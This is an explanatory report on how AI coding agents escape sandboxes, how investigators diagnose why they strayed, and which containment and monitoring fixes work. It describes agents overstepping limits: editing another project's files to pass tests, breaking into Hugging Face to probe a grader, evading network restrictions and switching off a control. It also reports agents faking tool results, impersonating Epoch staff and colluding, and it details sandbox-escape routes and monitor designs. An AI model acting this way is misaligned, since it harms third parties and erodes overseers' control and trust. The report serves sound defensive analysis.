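Some sandboxes permit everything except a list of forbidden operations, so their developers have to think of every way a program could affect the rest of the machine. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security report finding such an omission in Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Its macOS Seatbelt profile allowed operations by default and left access to some system features that could run programs outside the sandbox. They recommend forbidding everything by default and listing what the agent may do, which means a forgotten entry causes an error message instead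 of an escape.

Google accepted the report as a valid vulnerability but lowered its rating because it judged that an attack would be difficult. An attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. This is a reasonable way to rank attacks, but it is less relevant to an agent that strays by accident, since nobody has to deceive the user. The agent would still have to use one of the forgotten features by chance.

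A list of permitted commands can fail if the harness checks only their names. Cohen and colleagues found that the harness in Codex CLI approved a Git command because that command normally only displays information, without checking for options that changed what it did. OpenAI patched this in version 0.95.0. When investigating a write by an approved command, the team should therefore rerun the full command with its original options and in its original folder.

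### Permitted files that other programs run

Over several months, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar examined Cursor, Codex, Antigravity and Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI. In most of their findings, every write was permitted. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

In one example, a project folder in Cursor contained its own copy of the Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code), as is common, and the agent was allowed to change files there. Cursor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox. When it searched the project for interpreters, it executed the one it found, so whatever the agent had put in that file ran with the user's permissions. In another example, Cursor ran hook commands from a configuration file in the workspace, also outside the sandbox. Cursor has fixed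 both flaws, the hook flaw in version 3.0.0.

In this case, it is hard to say which layer should have refused the write. The path check and the kernel were right to allow it because the agent wrote to an authorised location. The program that later used the file could have refused, but its developers assumed that a person had put the file there. In the table of results, this case appears as a write that fails whenever the script repeats it from the agent's position. The investigator then has to use the process events to work backwards from the stray file to the program that wrote it, then to the files that program had read, and finally to the agent's change to one of them.

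Cohen and colleagues recommend that suppliers run such helper programs under the same limits as the agent, and that they ask the user before an agent changes a file that starts other programs. They also want products to record whether a person or an agent created each file and which outside program later read it. Pillar sells software that watches for this sequence, so it has an interest in the recommendation. But the process and file events from section two would give a team much of the same information.

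Services already running on the machine pose a related problem. Docker's background service can start containers with access to the host's files, and other programs send it commands through a socket, a special file used for communication. Cohen and colleagues found that agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach this socket. The service ran outside the sandbox, so the agent's limits didn't apply to what the service did. Making the socket's folder read-only doesn't block access, because connecting to a service doesn't count as changing a file. The harness has to hide the socket or forbid the connection.

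Pillar's table of seven findings, dated 20 July 2026, lists five as fixed or patched. The other two are the Antigravity profile and a task file in Antigravity that the editor later ran automatically. Google lowered the rating of both for the same reason, and the table lists no fix for either.

### When the kernel itself is at fault

A kernel flaw can defeat every mechanism that depends on the kernel. Few stray writes will have this cause, so it makes sense to check for it last, by comparing the kernel's version with published lists of repaired versions.

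On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Cowork's local mode on a Mac runs the agent in a Linux virtual machine. The researchers connected one folder to a new session, and the agent could read and write files all over the Mac without a permission prompt.

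One of the two conditions that made this possible was a Linux flaw, CVE-2026-46331, that let an ordinary user inside the virtual machine gain administrator rights there. When a program modifies shared data, the kernel is supposed to give it a private copy first. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46331* (2026), the code for editing network packets calculated how much to copy before determining exactly where every edit would go, so some edits could reach the shared data. The repaired code calculates this separately for each edit, after determining its position. The flaw resembles the gap in OpenClaw's path check, where the software also made a decision about a write before determining where it would land.

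The other condition was that Cowork shared the Mac's whole file system with the virtual machine as writable, but only the virtual machine's administrator could access it. Once the agent had administrator rights in the virtual machine, it could reach everything that the logged-in Mac user could. The agent went through a folder that Cowork had deliberately shared, so the separation between the virtual machine and the Mac did not fail.

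Cowork shared the entire disk with its virtual machine, although the user had connected only one folder. The attack also relied on a Linux kernel flaw, for which kernel developers had already published a fix in June. SOCRadar notes that the combined attack has no CVE number of its own. Patching the kernel blocks the researchers' attack, but another flaw that grants administrator rights in the virtual machine would expose the same files. Sharing only the connected folder would have limited the damage from either flaw. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, though the next version of Cowork runs tasks in the cloud by default. As of July, people who kept running Cowork locally had to restrict the shared folders themselves.

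## Finding out why the agent did it

The fault in the harness let the 13 writes through in the invented case, but it doesn't explain why the agent attempted them. Ten are easy to explain because the agent ran an ordinary install command and the installer chose where the files went. But the agent edited the three billing files itself, and it may try something similar after the supplier fixes the limit.

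### Five explanations and the evidence that separates them

An agent might edit a neighbouring project's files for at least five reasons. It may not have known that it was limited to its working directory, or may have thought that this particular write was allowed. It may have been unable to finish the task within that limit and kept trying. Its training may have rewarded shortcuts of this kind. Or it may have followed an instruction in something it read, such as a comment in a file.

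Several of these can be true at once, so it helps to use the three groups of causes that Ezell and colleagues propose. System factors come from the model's training, its standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available during the run. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without claiming that it thinks as people do, and "know" and "believe" are best read the same way. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but system and contextual factors produce them. An investigator who concludes that the agent misunderstood its task therefore still has to ask what made the misunderstanding likely.

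| Explanation | Causes involved | What the records would show | Replay that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't know the limit | System or cognitive | The limit is missing from the text the model received, or the model overlooked it | State the limit clearly |
| It thought the write was allowed | Contextual and cognitive | The reasoning cites a permission, or treats the folder as part of the task | Correct the misleading detail |
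| It couldn't finish and kept trying | Contextual and cognitive | Failed attempts come before the write | Make the task solvable, or let the agent report that it is blocked |
| Training had rewarded such shortcuts | System | The same behaviour appears in unrelated tasks | Give the task to an earlier version of the model |
| Text it read told it to | Contextual and cognitive | An instruction appears in a file or message before the write | Remove the text |

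A misleading detail may only partly explain what an agent did. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation whose fictional target had a name that matched a real domain. The instructions gave the models the name and the target's internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain. The name was the same in every run, so it can't by itself explain why only a few strayed.

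It can be just as hard to tell why an agent followed instructions hidden in text it read. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private information. They couldn't tell from the public record whether Copilot had mistaken the email's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside text might help in the first case but not the second. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the email as the model received it and the reasoning that followed.

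Training is the hardest cause to test for a team that only uses the model, and even developers can struggle. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company suspected that several training changes had combined badly, although each had looked beneficial alone. Comparing versions of a model gives better evidence than studying one version. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarises research on OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for successful attempts. The researchers implanted beliefs in o3 about what the grader rewarded and found that it followed the grader more closely as training went on. That makes a training explanation plausible for agents that cheat on tests, but it doesn't show that training caused any particular file write.

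### Finding the decision in a transcript

An investigator can start at the write and read backwards to the first mention of its location. The agent usually made the decision between that mention and the write, at the last point where it was still considering something else. The investigator should read the input the model received at that point, because the harness may already have replaced an early instruction with a summary. What happened just before the decision also matters, especially an error, a refusal or a message from another agent.

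In the invented case, the relevant part of the transcript runs from minute 12 to minute 24:

- At minute 12, the agent runs the install command. Its reasoning mentions only a missing package.
- At minute 16, one test still fails. It checks a due date that depends on settings in /work/billing.
- At minute 18, the agent tries to override the settings from inside /work/app, but the test still reads the billing files.
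- At minute 19, the reasoning notes that the files belong to another project. It then observes that the instructions require every test to pass.
- From minute 20 to minute 24, the agent edits the three files.

The agent decided to make the edit at minute 19. Its instructions were to keep working until all tests passed, and nobody had included the team's policy on where it could write. Nothing it had read contained an instruction to change the billing settings, so the team can rule out that it was following one. The agent had noticed that the files belonged to someone else, which makes it less likely that it mistook the folder for its own. But it may not have known that the policy forbade the edit.

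The reasoning at minute 19 is evidence, but not proof, that the agent acted because it couldn't complete the task within its limits. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. They also cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating. The stated reason can also be incomplete. This agent may have needed the test to pass and also have learned in training that graders seldom check how the agent made it pass.

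One way to test a stated reason is to check a prediction that follows from it. If the agent edited the files because it had no acceptable way to stop with a failing test, it should edit them less often when it has an acceptable way to stop.

### Replaying the run

The team restores the files from before the run on an isolated machine, with the same model version, sampling settings and harness. It starts each replay from the beginning, because if it changed the instructions halfway through, the model would still have its earlier reasoning from the old ones. It also sets the writable area to /work in every replay. Otherwise, the directory the model named in its first command would determine whether a billing edit could succeed, and the count would mix the model's choices with the effects of the fault in the harness.

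The team runs 50 replays with the original instructions and 50 with an added sentence saying that the agent may stop and report that it is blocked. It alternates between the two versions, in case the model's provider changes something during the test. A replay counts as a repeat if the agent edits any file in /work/billing.

| Instructions | Replays with a billing edit | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
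| Original | 18 of 50 | 36% | about 24–50% |
| With permission to report being blocked | 3 of 50 | 6% | about 2–16% |

The intervals show how far chance could have moved the observed rates. For an observed rate *p* in *n* replays, the Wilson formula gives the two ends as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The gap between the rates is 30 percentage points, with an interval of about 14 to 44. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance only about once in 2,500 such comparisons.

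This is good evidence that the lack of a permitted way to stop was a contributing cause. Permission to report would have prevented about 83% of the billing edits made under the original instructions, assuming it never causes an edit that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Chance alone leaves a range of roughly 47% to 95% around that estimate. One or two reruns are too few to rely on, because with a true rate of 36%, a single rerun would finish without a billing edit 64% of the time, and five in a row would about 11% of the time.

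The comparison can't show that being blocked was the only cause, because in three replays the agent edited the files even though it could have reported the problem. It also doesn't show how the sentence works, since mentioning a block may simply have hinted that limits existed. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length would test whether any change to the wording has an effect. All 100 replays lacked the write policy, so ignorance of the limit may have contributed, and adding the policy would test this. The rates apply only to this model on this task. A different task may tempt the agent more, and an agent that recognises a replay as a test may behave differently.

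### What METR and Redwood found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the largest published study of why agents strayed. It covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both research organisations.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' original reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, but the investigators accepted no payment.

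About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because the software weakness they had to use couldn't be exploited. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended any task to be impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden data that served as proof of success, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way.

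Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have submitted the data they already had and passed. Their false belief about the scorer was therefore an important part of the motive, and without it, their choice of target would be hard to explain.

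Most of the agents can't simply have missed the limit or thought the attack was allowed, because they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

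Messages from other agents also influenced what agents did. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. The simple account that each agent pursued its own score doesn't explain why an agent would give up its chance of success for the group.

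The evidence has several gaps:

- The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the transcripts show why some joined but not why others with impossible tasks may have stopped.
- They couldn't run the internal research model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They therefore had no way to replay its behaviour with one condition changed.
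- Agents had faked some tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The faked results that the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out larger forgeries. OpenAI's finding that its graders' and monitors' logs were unaffected may concern different records.
- The AI analysts were unreliable. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they repeatedly omitted evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident.

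OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) records public criticism of the short visits and the limited scope. The agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning and whether the benchmark had contributed, but not how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's interest in the result is a reason for caution, but the more serious limitation for a causal diagnosis is that nobody could replay the main model.

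### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic's incidents looked more like honest mistakes at first, because the models' instructions had described a simulation. But according to Raftari, Anthropic also identified problems with the models themselves. They showed motivated reasoning, in which a model favours the conclusion that lets it carry on, and a willingness to take harmful actions to achieve a narrow goal.

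The two problems would reinforce each other. A model has to abandon the exercise if it concludes that a system is real, but if it concludes that the system is simulated, it can continue and still appear to be following its instructions. This fits Claude Mythos 5's repeated reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

But the instructions did describe the surroundings as simulated, so a wrong conclusion isn't enough to prove motivated reasoning. An investigator could show the model the same evidence in two settings. In one, the model only has to decide whether the system is real. In the other, it also has to give up its task if it decides that the system is real. If it recognises the real system only when its task isn't at stake, its reasoning was probably motivated. If it makes the same mistake in both settings, the evidence was probably confusing.

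Anthropic's internal research model, by contrast, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Raftari takes this as a sign that developers can measure whether a model recognises its situation and stops safely. Google's vice-president of security engineering gave a similar account in TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*, explaining that Gemini had entered websites it thought were part of the test and had stopped in all three cases.

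These examples show that some models can stop before completing a task, but they are weak evidence of safety. Before stopping, Anthropic's research model had broken into an application and Gemini had gained access to all three companies. The models also had different tasks, so the difference in their behavior doesn't show that one was better trained than another. Replaying the same task with each model would be a fairer comparison.

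### An impossible task and an order never to stop

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, deliberately created the kind of pressure that OpenAI had created by accident. It asked agents to retrieve the official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the company wanted to know whether agents given an impossible task would take unauthorised actions while the model's built-in protections were on.

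On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy service and a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests to the decoy and sent 487 messages, some of them posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened by rereading the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

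The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were using a copy and found their way back to the real site. Trajectory Labs added further network restrictions, but agents got around those too. They also turned a shared software cache into a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to take part in more tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents made over 65,000 further requests. In separate tests without any network, agents switched off a fake control in all three complete runs, though this result is still consistent with a true rate as low as about 37%.

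Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) counts three events in October. It confirms that agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, but says they accessed no private data. Epoch couldn't independently verify which model was involved. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* explains that only Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November. It admits in Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* that it began them without Epoch's permission or enough safeguards, but points out that it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone.

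The experiment supports the explanation that agents keep trying when they are blocked, and it shows that the behaviour isn't limited to cybersecurity tasks. But the agents had both an impossible task and an order never to stop, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, Trajectory Labs could give some agents the same task without the order and others a solvable task with the order. The repeated order also makes the result a poor estimate of how often agents would do this in everyday use.

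### Containment or training?

Some people who have studied these incidents blame the developers' technical limits and monitoring, while others blame how the developers trained the models. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face break-in covers both, with separate parts for containment and alignment (trying to make models act as their developers intend).

One argument for containment is that developers can check a boundary more easily than a model's motives. People don't normally trust a program to stay out of other people's files. The agents in Irregular's tests could reach outside companies only because the internet connection was open. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* also blames poor monitoring, even in closed tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) arose from different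 control failures, and that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong remedy. It also notes that they all happened in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. AISI urges caution in interpreting its own incident, partly because of how it designed the evaluation.

The case for blaming training is that agents keep looking for gaps. OpenAI's repairs to its package store kept its agents off the internet for only about two days, and Trajectory Labs had a similar experience in October. Many of OpenAI's agents also continued after recognising that they were doing something wrong, and a firewall can't change that behaviour. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to the newsletter *AI #185*, OpenAI's chief scientist,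 Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment wasn't keeping pace with capabilities and that the ability to monitor models was eroding quickly.

One way to test these positions is to ask which single change, among those somebody could have made at the time, would have prevented each event. Without that limit the question isn't useful, because a perfect boundary would have prevented all of the events and a perfectly obedient model would have prevented nearly all.

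| Event | Possible change | Would it have been enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Claude and Gemini | Close the internet connection | Yes |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Repair the known flaws in the package store | No. OpenAI did this, and agents found another |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Remove the package store | Probably, but agents couldn't have installed software they needed |
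| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Remove the impossible tasks | Unknown, because nobody could replay the main model |
| Trajectory Labs | Isolate the agents from the start | Yes, for Epoch's site |
| Invented case | Compute the writable area correctly | Yes, for all 13 writes |
| Invented case | Let the agent report that it is blocked | No. Billing edits fall from 36% to 6% of replays, and the installer's ten writes remain |

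Containment does better than retraining on this test, most clearly for stray file writes. A correct limit also stops stray writes by an installer, whose behaviour has nothing to do with the model's training. The test is somewhat unfair to retraining, since no developer could have retrained a model overnight, but a team responding to an incident faces the same constraint.

The argument about training is stronger for future events. Suppose 1,000 agents face a task they can't finish within a corrected limit, and 36% of them try to get around it. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding an unknown flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30%. If only 6% try, that chance falls to about 6%. Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds would help about as much as halving the number of attempts, so neither side can claim that its remedy is enough on its own.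 The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but OpenAI's agents posted what they found, and hundreds of them switched to attacking Hugging Face after one agent had shown the others a way in.

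## Choosing which fixes to adopt

The team in the invented case has found two causes it can act on. The harness based its limit on a directory that the model supplied, and the agent had no permitted way to stop while a test was failing. Several fixes address each cause. Some would also stop escapes that the team hasn't seen yet, but these usually have bigger drawbacks.

### Ten candidates

The team compares the candidate fixes by whether they work if the model doesn't cooperate, what they cover, how much useful work they prevent, how long they take to deploy and what new risks they bring. The entries below are rough and will vary between products.

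| Fix | Works without the model's cooperation? | Covers | Cost in useful work | Time to deploy | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instruction | no | many kinds of escape, unreliably | almost none | minutes | staff mistake it for a limit |
| Patched path check | yes | this fault | none | days, once the supplier is ready | the patch contains another fault |
| Operating-system limit | yes | every write by the processes under it | some runs break | days to weeks | staff widen it to get runs working |
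| Separate machine for each run | yes | damage to neighbouring files, even from unknown faults | slower starts | weeks to months | shared folders undo the separation |
| Narrower credentials | yes | changes to other systems | some tasks lack access | days to weeks | the agent looks for other credentials |
| Human approval | yes, if the person notices | whatever the person sees | high | days | people approve without reading |
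| Monitoring with automatic stop | partly | whatever the monitor recognises | false alarms interrupt runs | weeks | a stop leaves files half changed |
| Solvable tasks and a permitted way to give up | no | escapes by blocked agents | some agents stop too early | days | agents report hard tasks as impossible |
| Retraining | no, since it works by changing how the model behaves | potentially every task | may reduce the model's abilities | weeks to months | the model learns to hide the behaviour |
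| Withdrawing the model | yes | everything that model does | all its work | hours | its replacement has unknown faults |

The patch is an easy choice because the supplier does the work and the agent loses nothing useful. But it fixes only one of the faults that could produce a wrong limit. An operating-system limit also protects against undiscovered faults in the path check, as long as it doesn't rely on the same faulty calculation. In the invented case, it did. To avoid this, the team could write the list of folders from its own policy and apply it before the harness starts.

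Giving each run its own virtual machine goes further. The agent works on a copy of the project, and a script collects the finished changes for review. The agent can't overwrite /work/billing because the machine doesn't contain it, and if it deletes the home directory, it deletes only the machine's own, which the team discards after the run. But every machine has to start up and download its packages again. A team could save time by sharing a writable package cache among the machines, but then one run could affect another again.

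Narrower credentials would not have stopped any of the 13 writes, because the agent didn't need a password to change those folders. They still limit what an agent can change elsewhere. For example, a download-only credential would have kept OpenAI's agents from building their first message board as they did. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent later rebuilt the board using requests that needed no credential, so the store also has to refuse anonymous writes.

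Clearer instructions take so little effort that they are worth adding in almost every case, but their wording matters. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to tell a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If the model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it may doubt what else it has been told about its surroundings. Likewise, for file writes, "write only in /work/app and /tmp" is safer than "all other folders are read-only".

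Part of the case for giving agents a permitted way to give up comes from ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI's agents were taking. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Removing all 198 might have prevented much of the activity, but some may be difficult rather than impossible, and developers use difficult tasks to measure what their best models can do. If agents can report that they are blocked, developers can keep those tasks, though some agents will stop too early. Raftari suggests that an agent's persistence should depend on its progress, its authorisation and the risk.

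### A ranking from patient safety

Hospitals also have to choose among fixes after an accident. *RCA2* (root cause analysis and actions), the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's 2015 guidance, ranks corrective actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker. A stronger action changes the equipment or surroundings so that safety depends less on people's attention and memory. For example, a hospital might replace revolving doors with powered sliding or swinging doors to prevent falls. Software changes and checklists are intermediate. The institute's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists double checks, warnings, new policies and training among the weaker actions.

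The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends at least one action rated stronger or intermediate for each cause. Weaker actions may be necessary in the meantime but are unlikely to be enough alone. This advice also suits agent incidents, because it would stop a team from closing one after only adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. Separate machines and operating-system limits resemble physical changes such as new doors, although the guidance would probably class both as software changes. Human approval is a double check, which the guidance rightly ranks near the bottom.

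The ranking fits agents badly where it depends on facts about people. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool* treats training as weak because it addresses human error directly instead of changing the system. But a model is part of the system, and retraining it changes every copy at once. The copies don't get tired or forget the training between runs. However, nobody can fully inspect what the model has learned. A second model that checks every action doesn't lose concentration as a second nurse might, but the agent's reasoning can mislead the second model.

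An agent that can't finish its task may also keep trying until it finds a gap in the fix, whereas patients don't search for a way past the new doors. A fix that would be permanent in a hospital may therefore need repeated testing when used on an agent. The ranking also leaves out cost and speed, which largely determine what a team can do on the first day.

In preliminary tests after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that running its models with a production harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This looks surprising because a system prompt is a written policy, which the ranking places among the weaker actions. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough, since about seven of the 700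 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have done so.

### What each fix is worth

The company in the earlier monitoring example runs agents 100,000 times a day and has 10 escapes. If each escape costs it $500 in repairs and lost work, the total is $5,000 a day. A free patch that prevents 60% of the escapes would save $3,000 a day. A kernel-enforced limit that prevents 95% would save $4,750, but it would break some legitimate runs at a cost of $1,000, so the net saving would be $3,750. If someone who costs $60 an hour spends a minute approving each run, the approvals cost $100,000 a day, or 20 times as much as the escapes.

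Adopting both the patch and the limit wouldn't save $6,750, which is more than the escapes cost in the first place. The two fixes stop many of the same escapes. If the limit already blocks everything that the patch would have prevented, adding the patch saves nothing. If the two work independently, together they prevent

1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.95) = 98%

of escapes, and adding the patch to the limit saves only another $150 a day.

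The $500 figure leaves out rare disasters. Suppose each escape also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, for example by destroying the only copy of a customer's data. This adds $5,000 to the expected cost of each escape, so the daily total rises from $5,000 to $55,000.

| Fix | Escapes prevented | Daily saving at $500 per escape | Daily saving with the rare loss included | Average time between $5 million losses |
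|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $0 | 100 days |
| Patch | 60% | $3,000 | $33,000 | 250 days |
| Kernel limit | 95% | $3,750 | $51,250 | 2,000 days |
| Both, if independent | 98% | $3,900 | $52,900 | 5,000 days |
| Approval of every run, if it never fails | 100% | −$95,000 | −$45,000 | no losses |

The kernel limit is still better than the patch, and its advantage has grown from $750 to $18,250 a day. The limit would now be the better choice even if broken runs cost $19,000 a day. Adding an independent patch as a second layer looked barely worthwhile at $150 a day, but it is now worth $1,650 a day, enough to pay for a good deal of engineering time.

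Having people approve every run still costs more than it could save. They could instead review only the 200 runs a day that the path check flags, while the harness holds each write until they decide. This would cost $200 a day, so it would pay for itself by preventing one escape every two and a half days, even if each escape costs only $500.

The value of a fix also depends on which fixes the company has already adopted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If each run in the example uses $1 of computing, monitoring every run costs $20,000 a day. With no other fix in place, monitoring would break even if it prevented about 36% of the expected loss. After the company adopts the kernel limit, the remaining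 expected loss is only $2,750 a day, so stray writes alone no longer justify the monitoring. Data theft and other harms that the limit doesn't address might still justify it.

The 1-in-1,000 figure accounts for 91% of the expected loss, and most teams would have to guess it. But the choice between the patch and the limit doesn't depend on it much. At 1 in 10,000, the limit still saves $8,500 a day and the patch saves $6,000.

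A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all escapes as equally dangerous. The escapes that get past a kernel limit may be the worst ones, such as those that exploit a flaw in the kernel. If the 5% that the limit misses account for half the risk of disaster, the company should expect a $5 million loss about every 200 days with the limit in place, instead of every 2,000.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic adopted

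The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* requires each fix to have a process measure or an outcome measure. A process measure shows whether staff have put the fix in place, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic published after summer 2026 shows only that they had put fixes in place.

| Fix | Needs the model's cooperation? | Reported as in place | Evidence that it works |
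|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, stronger isolation | no | frontier training without live internet access | a model got around the restrictions in September |
| Anthropic, stronger isolation | no | high-risk internal cybersecurity sandboxes | none reported in August |
| OpenAI, wider monitoring | partly | training runs and evaluations of its most capable models | caught a real breach within 15 minutes |
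| Anthropic, blocking classifier | partly | internal evaluations and some training | no detection rate reported in August |
| OpenAI, production harness and prompt | yes | customer products | over a hundredfold reduction in preliminary tests |
| Anthropic, clearer scope and solvable tasks | yes | outside evaluators agree to follow these practices | none reported in August |
| OpenAI, rewards for stopping safely | yes | still expanding in August | none reported in August |
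| Anthropic, repaired training environments | yes | over 10% flagged and fixed in spring | an indirect experiment |

OpenAI's plan of action covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and another around the cluster. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had cut its frontier training clusters off from the internet and had teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out. These measures cover a class of escapes, but OpenAI acknowledges that its new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research.

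The September breach happened less than a month after OpenAI published its plan. It shows why a list of completed changes can't replace a test of the boundary. The model gained only limited access through one gap, so the breach doesn't show that the new isolation is useless.

Anthropic moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also searched recent internal evaluations and found no run in which a model broke through Anthropic's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did use several misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic ran this search while its evaluations were paused, so the search covered only earlier runs and can't show whether the new isolation works.

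There is better evidence for OpenAI's monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a series of checks that use more computing power as suspicion grows. Small classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs anything suspicious. OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag, to find cases they missed. Activity from training runs of its most advanced models and from its staff's use of Codex skips the classifiers and goes straight to the second model.

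OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with this system running. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI reconstructed the incident itself, and no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had also used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. If the current system includes those improvements, the replay was an easy test. The real breach in September is stronger evidence that the system can detect escapes, because OpenAI couldn't have tuned the monitors to it in advance. However, the automatic stop failed that time.

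The second model reviews training runs at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. That is still slow for catching stray file writes. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it looks for aggressive probing, attempted escapes and unexpected internet access, so it may miss a file edit that looks ordinary.

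The auto-review mode in Codex is closer to what a team with a coding agent needs. When a tool call requires extra permissions, a second model reviews it before it runs, then blocks it if it is risky or asks the user. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined from the Hugging Face incident. But it would not have helped with the 13 writes in the invented case, because the sandbox already allowed them without extra permissions.

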